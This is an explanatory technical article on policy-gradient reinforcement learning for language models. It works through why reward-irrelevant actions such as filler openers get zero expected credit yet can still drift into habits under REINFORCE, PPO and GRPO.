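# Why policy-gradient training strengthens actions that do not affect reward

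## What does a policy-gradient update do to the actions in an episode?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Policy-gradient methods are a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, now standard in training large language models. The agent picks its actions at random, with probabilities that reflect what it has learned so far, and the algorithm then makes the actions it took in well-rewarded attempts more likely.

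Most episodes contain some actions that don't affect the outcome. For example, a language model may begin a correct solution with a pleasantry, or re-check a sum that was obviously right. In theory, such actions get no credit on average, but trained agents often pick them up as habits. The update rule shows how both can be true.

### Policies and logits

An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task. At each step the agent is in some situation, or *state*, and takes an *action*. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives each action $a$ available in state $s$ a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The *return* $G_t$ is the total reward from the action at step $t$ to the end of the episode.

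Language models fit this scheme. In the Stanford lecture notes *Policy Gradient Methods*, Van Roy (2025) treats the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the action. An episode might start with a math problem and end with a finished solution and a reward that indicates whether the solution is correct.

The network does not produce probabilities directly. It produces a *logit* for each action, an unbounded number $z_a$, and a *softmax* turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

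$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

The action probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 1,000 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, as McGill University's *Policy Gradient Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) points out. So with two actions, a single logit $z$ is enough, and the softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. Because the probabilities must sum to one, making one action more likely always makes at least one other action less likely.

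### The REINFORCE update

The *score* is the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. It is the direction in parameter space that makes that action more likely. For a softmax, the score's entry for the logit of the sampled action is $1 - \pi(a \mid s)$, and its entry for the logit of any other action $b$ is $-\pi(b \mid s)$. Moving along the score therefore raises the sampled action's logit and lowers all the others, with a larger increase when the sampled action was less probable.

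The basic policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, multiplies each score by the return that followed:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, a small positive number. For every action in the episode, the update moves the policy's parameters in the direction that makes the action more likely, in proportion to the reward that came afterwards. A negative return reverses the direction.

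This rule is enough for an agent to learn from. Van Roy applies it to a choice between two actions, with a step size of 0.05. One action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and the other does so with probability 0.4. Over many rounds, the policy concentrates on the better action. That action is rewarded more often when the agent tries it, so the rule raises its probability more often, without ever comparing the two actions directly.

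*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) is the best-known treatment of the algorithm and proves why it works. The *expected update* is the average update over all the episodes that the current policy could produce. With a single fixed step size, it is proportional to the gradient of expected reward, so on average the parameters move in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. A single update can move them in a different direction.

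Williams's version of the rule also contains a *baseline* $b$, a number that the algorithm subtracts from the return before the update and chooses without looking at the action it is crediting. What remains is the *advantage*:

$$A_t = G_t - b, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The baseline $b$ is often a running average of past rewards. The advantage is then positive for an episode that earned more reward than usual, and the update raises the probabilities of the sampled actions. If the episode earned less than usual, the advantage is negative and the update lowers them. Setting $b = 0$ gives the plain rule.

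### One update, worked through

Suppose a model answers a yes/no question in two steps. It first writes an opener, either "Well" or "So", and then an answer. The answer is right 90% of the time whichever opener the model writes. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The opener is an *irrelevant action*, meaning a choice whose alternatives all lead to the same expected return under the current policy, in this case 0.9.

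In this example, the model writes "Well" with probability $p$, the sigmoid of a single logit $z$. The logit starts at 0, so the model initially writes each opener half the time. The score for this logit is $1 - p$ if the model writes "Well" and $-p$ if it writes "So". Williams derived the same expression for a unit with two possible outputs. The example uses no baseline and a step size of 1, which is far too large for real training but makes the changes in $z$ easy to see.

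Now run one episode. The model happens to write "Well", and then gives the right answer. The return is 1, so the logit changes by

$$\Delta z = \alpha \times G \times (1 - p) = 1 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

and the probability of "Well" goes from 0.50 to $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or about 0.62. The opener did nothing for the answer, and the model is now noticeably more inclined to use it.

The same update also makes the right answer more likely. Suppose the answer has its own logit and, as in the example, a probability of 0.9. Its score is $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, so its logit rises by 0.1 and its probability goes from 0.90 to about 0.91. The opener's logit rose five times as much, even though the opener doesn't affect the reward and the algorithm multiplied both scores by the same return of 1. The difference comes entirely from the score, which is larger for choices to which the model gave a lower probability.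 The calculation doesn't include how much each choice contributed to the reward. Measuring the opener's contribution would require comparing this episode with what happens after "So", which a single episode doesn't show.

Adding a baseline changes the multiplier, but the opener still shares it with the answer that follows. With $b = 0.9$, a right answer gives an advantage of 0.1, and the logit for "Well" rises by 0.05 instead of 0.5. If the answer is wrong, the advantage is $-0.9$ and the logit falls by 0.45, which lowers the probability of "Well" to about 0.39.

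### One reward for thousands of tokens

In the example, the opener and the answer have the same return because the only reward arrives at the end. An action's return is the sum of all the rewards still to come, so if later rewards are not discounted, a single final reward gives every action the same return. Williams described this case in his episodic version of REINFORCE, which changes each parameter by the final reward minus the baseline, multiplied by the sum of the scores over the whole episode. He remarked that it works by "essentially spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times", and reported that it was especially slow to learn.

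Developers have trained some very capable language models this way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason from rewards on the finished response alone. One reward was for a correct final answer, which a program checked. A second, with equal weight, was for putting the reasoning between the required tags. The rewards put no other constraints on the reasoning. For each question, the model produced 16 responses of up to 32,768 tokens each, a limit that DeepSeek later doubled. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

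So the same number may multiply the update for tens of thousands of separate choices in a response. These include decisive steps in a calculation, but also openers, connectives, restatements of the question and second looks at steps that were already right. If the response did better than its baseline, the update pushes up the probability of every one of these choices.

Giving every token in a response the same multiplier is still the usual arrangement. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists the uniform spreading of a single final reward among the field's "simplifying defaults". In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (October 2026), Hu, Zhu and colleagues try to solve the problem of the shared multiplier, noting that the resulting pushes do not always point toward higher reward for an individual token. *On the Policy Gradient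 Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that the multiplier is uniform and concludes that all tokens in a successful response are reinforced equally, including irrelevant preamble and filler. That is right about the multiplier but not quite right about the push, which also depends on the score and was larger for the filler in the worked example.

### The group advantage and the clipping rule

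Most language-model training of this kind uses refinements of REINFORCE, and two formulas cover what matters about them here.

The first is the advantage in GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, the method behind DeepSeek-R1. Earlier systems often trained a second large network just to predict returns and used its predictions as the baseline. GRPO saves that expense by having the model write a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and comparing them with one another. ($G$ without a subscript is the standard symbol for the size of the group and has nothing to do with the return.) If the responses earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

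$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The group's average reward serves as the baseline, and dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard questions on a common scale. If nine of ten responses to the yes/no question are right, the mean reward is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so each right response gets an advantage of about 0.33 and the wrong one gets $-3$. If all ten are right, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. In GRPO, each token gets the advantage of the response it belongs to, regardless of its position (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Exploration vs Exploitation*).

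The second formula comes from PPO, proximal policy optimization, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced and from which GRPO descends. Generating episodes is expensive, so one would like to take several update steps on the same batch. Doing that with the plain rule tends to move the policy much too far. PPO therefore keeps track of how much the probability of each sampled action has changed since the agent produced the batch:

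$$\rho_t = \frac{p_t^{\text{now}}}{p_t^{\text{then}}}$$

Here $p_t^{\text{now}}$ is the probability that the current policy gives to the action taken at step $t$, and $p_t^{\text{then}}$ is the probability that the same action had when the agent sampled it. PPO maximizes the average over the batch of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ by the nearer end of that range. At the first step the ratio is 1, the clipping does nothing, and the gradient is the familiar advantage times score. Once an action with a positive advantage has become more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as before, the expression stops growing and the incentive to raise the probability further disappears. The same happens to an action with a negative advantage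 once its ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$. Taking the minimum keeps the rule one-sided: if an action has moved the wrong way, the gradient that would bring it back stays in force.

Schulman and colleagues got their best results with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, which averaged 0.82 across seven simulated robotics tasks. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The same objective without clipping or a penalty averaged $-0.39$, worse than a random policy, largely because it failed badly on one task.

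In the "Well"/"So" example, a limit of 0.2 means that clipping starts once the probability of "Well" passes 0.60. The single step to 0.62 would still happen in full, because clipping has no effect until the ratio has left the permitted range. A second step on the same episode would then leave the probability of "Well" unchanged. GRPO uses this clipped expression with its own group advantage in place of $A_t$, and usually adds a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model.

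The update applies the same advantage to the opener as to the answer. One update therefore raised the probability of "Well" from 0.50 to 0.62, although the word had no effect on whether the answer was right. But the change in the logit for "Well" averages exactly zero over all the episodes the model could have produced, because successful episodes that open with "So" are just as common and lower it by the same 0.5.

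## Why does an irrelevant action get zero expected credit?

The pushes toward "Well" and "So" would cancel even if the model wrote one far more often than the other. The proof requires only that the action probabilities sum to one and that the expected return is the same whichever action the agent takes.

### The score averages to zero

In any state $s$, the policy's probabilities satisfy

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 1$$

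This is true for every setting of the parameters $\theta$. Changing the parameters therefore can't change the sum, and its gradient is zero:

$$\sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0$$

By the ordinary rule for differentiating a logarithm, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta / \pi_\theta$, so each term $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Substituting this gives

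$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0$$

The left-hand side is the average score in state $s$, with each action's score weighted by the probability that the policy takes it. OpenAI's *Part 3*, an online teaching chapter on policy optimization, calls the equation the expected grad-log-prob lemma because its author knew of no standard name. For continuous actions, the proof is the same except that an integral replaces the sum, as in *DIA* (2026), a paper on training diffusion policies.

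Suppose the model writes "Well" only 1% of the time. The score for its logit is then 0.99 in one episode out of a hundred and $-0.01$ in the other ninety-nine. The average is zero because the one large positive score exactly offsets the ninety-nine small negative ones.

### From zero score to zero credit

The expected credit for a choice is the average of the return multiplied by the score. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy. Averaging first over what happens after each action, and then over the actions themselves, gives

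$$\mathbb{E}\big[G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s) \,\big|\, s\big] = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)$$

For an irrelevant action, $Q(s,a)$ is the same number $c$ for every alternative. It comes out of the sum as a constant, and what remains is the average score:

$$c \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = c \times 0 = 0$$

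A common shorter version of the argument assumes that the return is statistically independent of the action, given the state. The average of return times score is then the average return times the average score, and the average score is zero. The longer version makes a slightly weaker assumption, that both openers have the same expected return. The credit is therefore zero even if one opener makes the return more variable than the other.

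Because the score has mean zero, its average product with the return equals their covariance. In *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the credit for the rest of an episode as the covariance between success and the sum of the remaining scores, given the history so far.

With two openers, the formula reduces to

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z] = \alpha\, p(1-p)\,\big(Q_{\text{Well}} - Q_{\text{So}}\big)$$

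Both openers lead to a right answer 90% of the time, so the difference in brackets is zero, whatever the value of $p$. One can also check the result by listing everything that can happen when $p = 0.5$ and the step size is 1:

| Opener | Answer | Probability | Change in logit, no baseline | Change in logit, baseline 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Well" | right | 0.45 | +0.50 | +0.05 |
| "Well" | wrong | 0.05 | 0 | −0.45 |
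| "So" | right | 0.45 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| "So" | wrong | 0.05 | 0 | +0.45 |

Multiplying each change by its probability and adding the results gives zero in both columns. If the answer were right only 80% of the time after "So", the expected change would be $0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.025$ in favor of "Well".

An irrelevant action gets zero expected credit even when the reward is random. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which an agent picks one of two actions with equal probability, and a fair coin then decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. With a baseline of 0.5 and a step size of 1, every episode moves the logit up or down by 0.25. These changes average to zero because the coin is independent of the choice.

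One practical concern is a robot that drops a hammer and keeps trying to pick it up until time runs out. Once success is impossible, nothing the robot does can change the return, so all its later actions get zero expected credit. GRPO still gives the whole failed attempt a negative advantage, which lowers the probability of each of those actions.

In the extreme case where rewards are random, every action is irrelevant. All policies then have the same expected return, so the expected policy gradient is exactly zero. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to test training algorithms for language models. RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group, left performance unchanged, as the theory predicts.

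### Baselines and rewards already received

The proof works for any multiplier that doesn't depend on the action, such as a baseline $b$. On average, the baseline contributes $b$ times the average score, which is zero. Subtracting it therefore changes individual updates but not their average, which is why the baseline is called *unbiased*.

Many different quantities can serve as a baseline. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) proves that the baseline for a choice can use anything the choice doesn't influence. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Weber, Heess and colleagues, 2019) defines a baseline as any quantity whose product with the score averages to zero.

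A baseline may use information from later in the episode if that information is independent of the action given the state. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber et al., 2020) gives the example of Alice, who joins a soccer game with children she has never met. Alice plays badly, but her side wins because her teammate Megan is very good. The basic update then makes everything Alice did in the game more likely. An ordinary baseline doesn't help much, because before the game Alice could only have guessed that her side had an even chance. A baseline that accounted for Megan's skill would have predicted the win, so the advantage would have been close to zero. This baseline is valid because Alice's play had no effect on Megan's skill.

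The same argument shows that an action gets zero expected credit for rewards that came before it. When the agent draws its action at step $t$, an earlier reward is already fixed, so it multiplies the score of every possible action equally. Textbooks often justify dropping such rewards "by causality", since an action can't affect the past. Siboni (2026), in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations*, shows that this phrase is shorthand for a calculation. With the history held fixed, the past reward is a constant that can be taken outside the average, and the average score that remains is zero. OpenAI's chapter describes the past-reward terms as having "zero mean, but nonzero variance", so leaving them out, as the return $G_t$ does, removes noise without changing the expected gradient.

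The argument doesn't generally hold for rewards that come after the action, because a later reward can carry information about which action the agent took. OpenAI's *Proof for Don't Let the Past Distract You* illustrates this with a person who is equally likely each morning to go jogging or to go to work early. The chance of a jog is still 50% if we know what happened the day before, but it drops to zero if we know that the person went to work early. The argument does hold for later rewards when the action is irrelevant. A right answer is equally likely after either opener, so it gives no clue about which one the model wrote.

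Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, turn this idea into a measure of an action's contribution. When a single reward comes at the end, their coefficient is

$$w = \frac{P(\text{reward} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{reward} \mid s)} - 1$$

The coefficient is the chance of reward after action $a$ divided by the chance when the agent follows its policy, minus 1. For "Well", this is $0.9/0.9 - 1 = 0$. If "So" led to a right answer only 80% of the time, the overall chance would be 0.85, and the coefficient for "Well" would be about 0.06. By Bayes' rule, the coefficient is also the relative change in the action's probability once we know that the reward arrived.

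An action can also affect one part of a reward and not another. In *Factored Policy Gradients*, Spooner, Vadori and Ganesh (2021) study problems where the objective is a sum of parts and each component of an action influences only some of them. They prove that dropping the unaffected parts from a component's update introduces no bias, because those parts add variance but contribute nothing on average. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, for example, a token that affected only the reasoning tags would get all its expected credit from the reward for those tags, even though the update multiplied its score by the total reward.

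### Correlation with success

An irrelevant action gets zero expected credit even if it tends to occur alongside a useful one. Suppose a model checks its arithmetic in half of its episodes. In every episode, it writes "Great" or "Okay" before its answer, and the word has no effect on the answer. After a check, the model writes "Great" 90% of the time and answers correctly 90% of the time. Without a check, it writes "Great" 10% of the time and answers correctly 60% of the time.

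Over all episodes, 87% of the answers that follow "Great" are right, compared with 63% of those that follow "Okay". But the expected credit for "Great" is still zero. When the model has just done a check, the score for "Great" is 0.1 on the 90% of occasions when the model writes it and $-0.9$ on the other 10%. The answer is right equally often in both cases, so the expected change in the logit, with no baseline and a step size of 1, is

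$$0.9 \times (0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9) = 0$$

Without a check it is

$$0.6 \times (0.1 \times 0.9 - 0.9 \times 0.1) = 0$$

The check itself does get credit. It raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 90%, so the expected change in its logit is $0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.075$.

The reason is that the check is already part of the context when the model chooses its word, and given that context the policy chooses at random. Similarly, a medical trial can assign treatments at random within each group of patients. The severely ill may get one treatment more often than the mildly ill do, but a comparison within each group is still fair. In a policy-gradient update, the score adjusts for such differences in frequency, because the increase for each action is smaller in contexts where the model takes that action more often.

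The expected credit is also zero when the correlation comes from a shared situation instead of an earlier action. For example, a model might write a cheerful opener mostly on easy questions, which it also answers correctly more often. The opener's credit averages to zero over questions of any given difficulty, so it also averages to zero over a mixture of difficulties. Zhao and colleagues show that this argument works even if the policy can't see the feature being held fixed, such as a difficulty that the model can't recognize, as long as the action still has the probabilities that the policy gave it. The lemma also holds for the gradient with respect to every parameter in the network, so the word's own score term still averages to zero when the network uses the same parameters in many contexts.

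### Three meanings of "irrelevant"

The proof that an irrelevant action gets zero expected credit assumes that the action and its alternatives have equal expected returns under the current policy. "Well" and "So" meet this condition as long as the model answers equally well after both. People also call actions irrelevant for other reasons, but those reasons don't guarantee zero expected credit.

An action may also have no effect on the environment and still affect what the agent does next. The opener doesn't change the question or how the answer is graded, but the words a language model writes depend on the words it has already written. If the model's answers were right 90% of the time after "Well" and 80% after "So", then "Well" would get the positive credit of 0.025 calculated above. That credit would be correct, because with this policy "Well" leads to more right answers, even though most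 readers would call the word filler.

Finally, an action may be no better than some of its alternatives but better than others. Add a third opener that breaks the required format, so that the response never earns a reward. For a softmax with a separate logit for each action, the expected change in the logit of action $a$ works out to

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_a] = \alpha\, \pi(a \mid s)\,\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)$$

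where $V(s)$ is the expected return in the state, averaged over the policy's actions. If the three openers start out equally likely, $V(s)$ is 0.6. The expected change is then $+0.1$ for "Well", $+0.1$ for "So" and $-0.2$ for the third opener. Choosing between "Well" and "So" makes no difference to the return, but both get positive credit because the third opener is worse.

### What the result leaves open

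The expected credit is zero only for an action's own score term. In a neural network, the actions in an episode share parameters, so the term that makes a right answer more likely can also change the probability of "Well", and the proof does not limit that effect.

The result also assumes that the weight on the score doesn't depend on the irrelevant choice. Zhao and colleagues show how easily a training rule can violate this. In their coin-flip example, suppose the algorithm discards the update whenever the agent took the first action and got no reward. This removes one of four equally likely updates, which would have lowered the logit by 0.25. The average change rises from zero to 1/16, so training now favors the first action, although a coin still decides every reward. When the reward is 1 or 0, GRPO's group advantage doesn't cause this problem by itself, because it depends only on the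 rewards, which an irrelevant choice doesn't affect.

Zero expected credit also does not prove that an action is irrelevant. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, an agent uses the same logit in two equally common scenes. The first action wins in the first scene, and the second action wins in the second. When the agent picks each action half the time, the expected credit is $+1/4$ in the first scene and $-1/4$ in the second. The average is zero, even though the choice decides the outcome every time.

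The result describes the average of one update at a fixed policy. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that any one finite batch can give an irrelevant action nonzero credit. The update then changes the policy, so the next average is taken at the new policy. A previously irrelevant action may also begin to affect reward if the agent's later choices come to depend on it.

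In the worked example, one lucky episode left the probability of "Well" at 0.62. At that probability, a right answer after "Well" raises its logit by 0.38 and happens in 56% of episodes, while a right answer after "So" lowers it by 0.62 and happens in 34%. Weighted by how often they happen, these changes also cancel, so the expected update does not move the probability back toward 0.50. The expected change would still be zero if the model wrote "Well" 99% of the time.

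Even a habit that does some harm can be hard to remove once it is this strong. Suppose writing "Well" lowered the chance of a right answer by one percentage point. If the model wrote "Well" half the time, the expected change in that word's logit would be $-0.0025$ per update. If it wrote "Well" 99% of the time, $p(1-p)$ would be only about 0.01, and the expected change would be about $-0.0001$, or 25 times smaller.

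## Do the random pushes from finite batches cancel out?

A finite batch can give an irrelevant action credit or blame by chance. One batch may wrongly reward an opener, and another may wrongly punish it. The policy accumulates the sum of these errors, which tends to grow over training even though their average shrinks toward zero.

### The size of one push

Take a batch of $B$ episodes, each of which contains the choice between "Well" and "So". If the algorithm averages the updates from the batch, the logit changes by

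$$\Delta z = \frac{\alpha}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} w_i s_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight on episode $i$, which is its return or its advantage, and $s_i$ is the score: $1-p$ if the model wrote "Well" and $-p$ if it wrote "So". The score averages to zero, and its average square is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The opener has no effect on the reward, so the weight is independent of the score. The episodes are also independent of one another, so their variances add up:

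$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta z) = \frac{\alpha^2\, \mathbb{E}[w^2]\, p(1-p)}{B}$$

The typical size of a push is its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. For a single episode with $\alpha = 1$, $p = 0.5$ and no baseline, the mean squared weight is 0.9 and the typical push is 0.47. A baseline of 0.9 would reduce the typical push to 0.15.

In GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the mean squared weight exactly 1 whenever the group contains both right and wrong answers. With 16 responses and $p = 0.5$, the typical push is then $0.125\alpha$. A group with identical rewards contributes nothing, so the pushes become rarer on questions the model nearly always gets right.

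Some choices, such as how to begin the next sentence, come up many times in one response. If the algorithm adds up the pushes from $k$ occurrences, they all have the same weight. The scores at different positions are uncorrelated, so the variances add again, and the typical push on a shared logit is $\sqrt{k}$ times as large as it would be from one occurrence.

### Chance correlation in a group of 16

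The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero. It follows that the change in the logit of a two-way choice is

$$\Delta z = \alpha \times \mathrm{corr}(\text{trait}, \text{reward}) \times \mathrm{std}(\text{trait})$$

where the trait is 1 in responses that have it, such as those that open with "Well", and 0 in the rest. The correlation and the standard deviation are those within the group. So a trait gains whenever it happens to correlate with reward among these particular responses.

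Sixteen responses are very few for estimating a correlation. If there is no true relationship, the correlation in a sample of $n$ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is about 0.26 for a group of 16. About 95% of chance correlations then lie between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. A long response contains a great many arbitrary choices, and out of 1,000 independent traits, about 50 will fall outside that range and look clearly helpful or harmful. (The exact share varies from trait to trait, because in such a small group the correlation can take only a few values.)

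Suppose eight of the 16 responses are right and eight open with "Well". By chance, four of the right responses would open that way on average. If six do, the correlation is 0.5 and the logit rises by $0.25\alpha$. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, happens by chance 13% of the time.

The update changes every trait in proportion to its correlation with reward, whether that correlation is real or accidental. Even a correlation of 0.3 in 16 observations, which a statistician would ignore, changes the policy.

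### Why the errors add up

Each new group of responses produces accidental correlations that are independent of those in earlier groups. Over $n$ updates, the average push therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the total push grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$.

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and groups of 16, a typical push on an evenly balanced choice is 0.0125. After 10,000 updates, the average push is typically about 0.0001, but the total is around 1.25, enough to move the probability of "Well" from 50% to either 78% or 22%. The true change is a little smaller because the pushes weaken as the probability moves away from 50%. Accumulated change with no preferred direction is called *random drift*.

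Training still works because the pushes on a useful action mostly point the same way. If a trait present in half the responses has a true correlation of 0.1 with reward, its expected push in each update is 0.005, less than half the size of the noise. Over 1,000 updates, those pushes would add up to 5 if they stayed the same size, compared with about 0.4 from noise. The noise also moves every irrelevant trait a little.

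### What happens to the logit in the long run

Suppose training on the one-logit example continues forever, with plain REINFORCE, no baseline and a fixed step size. The logit is then a *martingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. Its steps are bounded, because no episode can change it by more than $\alpha$.

By a standard theorem, a martingale with bounded steps either settles at a finite value or swings without limit in both directions. This logit can't settle. At any finite value, both openers still have some probability, and every right answer moves the logit by at least $\alpha$ times the smaller of the two probabilities. The model keeps giving right answers 90% of the time, so the steps can't shrink to zero while the logit stays near a finite value. The logit must therefore swing without limit. Given enough time, the model will write "Well" more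 than 99.9% of the time, later "So" more than 99.9% of the time, and it will keep switching between such extremes.

The probability of "Well" can stay near one extreme for a very long time. When it is 99% and the step size is 1, a right answer after "Well" raises the logit by only 0.01. A right answer after "So" lowers the logit by 0.99, but this happens only about once in 111 episodes, and even then the probability of "Well" falls only to 97%.

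The logit is certain to return to zero eventually, but the average wait is infinite. If the average wait were finite, the optional stopping theorem would make the expected logit at the moment of return equal to its starting value, which is 4.6 at a probability of 99%. That is impossible, because the logit is zero or below at that moment. A real training run is finite, so it may well end before the logit returns, and the model will then appear to have a fixed habit.

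Zero expected change in the logit is not the same as zero expected change in the probability. With "Well" at 0.62 and a step size of 1, for example, the probability falls by half a percentage point on average. The sigmoid curve flattens toward the extremes, so above 50% a drop in the logit costs more probability than an equal rise adds. For small steps,

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta p] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(1-2p)\,p(1-p)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta z)$$

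The average probability therefore moves slightly toward 50%. This shift doesn't stop the swings, and it is tiny once a habit is strong. At 99%, with the same step size, the shift is less than a hundredth of a percentage point per update.

### The comparison with genetic drift

Population geneticists study a similar process. In the Wright–Fisher model, a population contains a fixed number $N$ of copies of a gene, and each new generation is a random sample, with replacement, from the last. Suppose a variant makes no difference to survival and has a share $p$ of the copies. Its share in the next generation is $p$ on average, with variance

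$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

Eventually the variant either disappears or takes over completely (*fixation*). Both outcomes are permanent, because a variant with no copies left can't reappear in the sample. The chance of fixation equals the variant's starting share, because its expected share never changes and its final share must be 0% or 100%. A variant that starts at 10% therefore takes over in 10% of cases.

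Some AI training comes close to this. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) analyzes repeated training on text that earlier models wrote. If each new model reproduces the word frequencies in a finite sample of the previous model's text, those frequencies follow the Wright–Fisher model exactly. A word with a 1% share has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100 words. If the new text fully replaces the old, a word that is absent from the sample never returns.

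Real networks don't copy frequencies so faithfully. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026), trained sequence generators gave some probability to items absent from their training data, and so lost variety more slowly than the Wright–Fisher model predicts. In principle, a softmax also gives every action a nonzero probability.

### Drift in GRPO

Two papers from 2026 use the same model to explain what happens to equally good responses under GRPO. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues) treats each prompt as a choice among a few recurring ways of solving it. It compares the systematic part of the update to natural selection and the error from using a finite group to genetic drift. The random fluctuations are proportional to the learning rate divided by $\sqrt{G}$, where $G$ is the group size. For a two-way choice, the paper's formula for the variance of the average score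 reduces to $p(1-p)/G$.

In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) draw $B$ solutions from the current policy and add the difference between their frequencies and the policy's probabilities to each update as noise. This noise has mean zero and a total variance below $1/B$. In their noise-free equations, GRPO leaves the relative shares of correct solutions unchanged, so nothing counteracts the noise. They conclude that the policy drifts among correct solutions until only one of them or a small subset remains.

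They also ran a simulation in which a policy chose among 12 solutions, eight of them correct, for 5,000 steps. They counted a run as fixated once a single solution had at least 75% of the probability and one cluster of similar correct solutions had at least 90%. With batches of 16, the median run fixated after about 4,700 steps. With batches of 64, fixation did not occur within 5,000 steps. This fits the theory, since the larger batch would need roughly 19,000 steps if drift time is proportional to batch size. But it is weak evidence that batch noise caused the fixation, because the GRPO update that the paper specifies for this simulation gives every correct solution the same score whatever the batch contains. It is therefore unclear how the noise entered.

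A more general problem is that both papers add Wright–Fisher noise directly to the probabilities, whereas an ordinary policy-gradient update adds noise to the logits. A small change in a logit changes the probability $p$ by only $p(1-p)$ times as much. Wright–Fisher noise therefore makes the random changes in probability four times too large when $p$ is 50%, and about 100 times too large when it is 99%.

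This greatly affects how fast habits form. Let $c = \alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}[w^2]/B$, so that each update has variance $c\,p(1-p)$, in either the logit or the probability. The table gives the average number of updates until one of two options, each starting at 50%, first reaches a given share, assuming that individual steps are small.

| One option reaches | Noise in the logit | Wright–Fisher noise in the probability |
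|---|---|---|
| 90% | 24/c | 0.74/c |
| 99% | 236/c | 1.3/c |
| 99.9% | 2,100/c | 1.4/c |
| 100% | never | 1.4/c |

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and GRPO groups of 16, $c$ is 1/1,600. The Wright–Fisher model predicts a 90% habit after about 1,200 updates, compared with about 38,000 in the logit model. In the logit model, noise leaves the expected logit unchanged but moves the average probability toward 50%. The Wright–Fisher model keeps the expected probability unchanged, so the average logit moves away from zero, as the log-ratio equation in Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's appendix also implies.

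### Permanent habits and long spells

Whether a habit can become permanent depends on how fast the steps shrink as the alternative gets rarer. Suppose the model writes "Well" many times in a row. Under ordinary REINFORCE, each right answer adds about $\alpha$ to the odds of "Well" against "So". After $n$ right answers, the chance of "So" is therefore roughly $1/(\alpha n)$. These chances sum to infinity over all future episodes, so the model is certain to write "So" again eventually.

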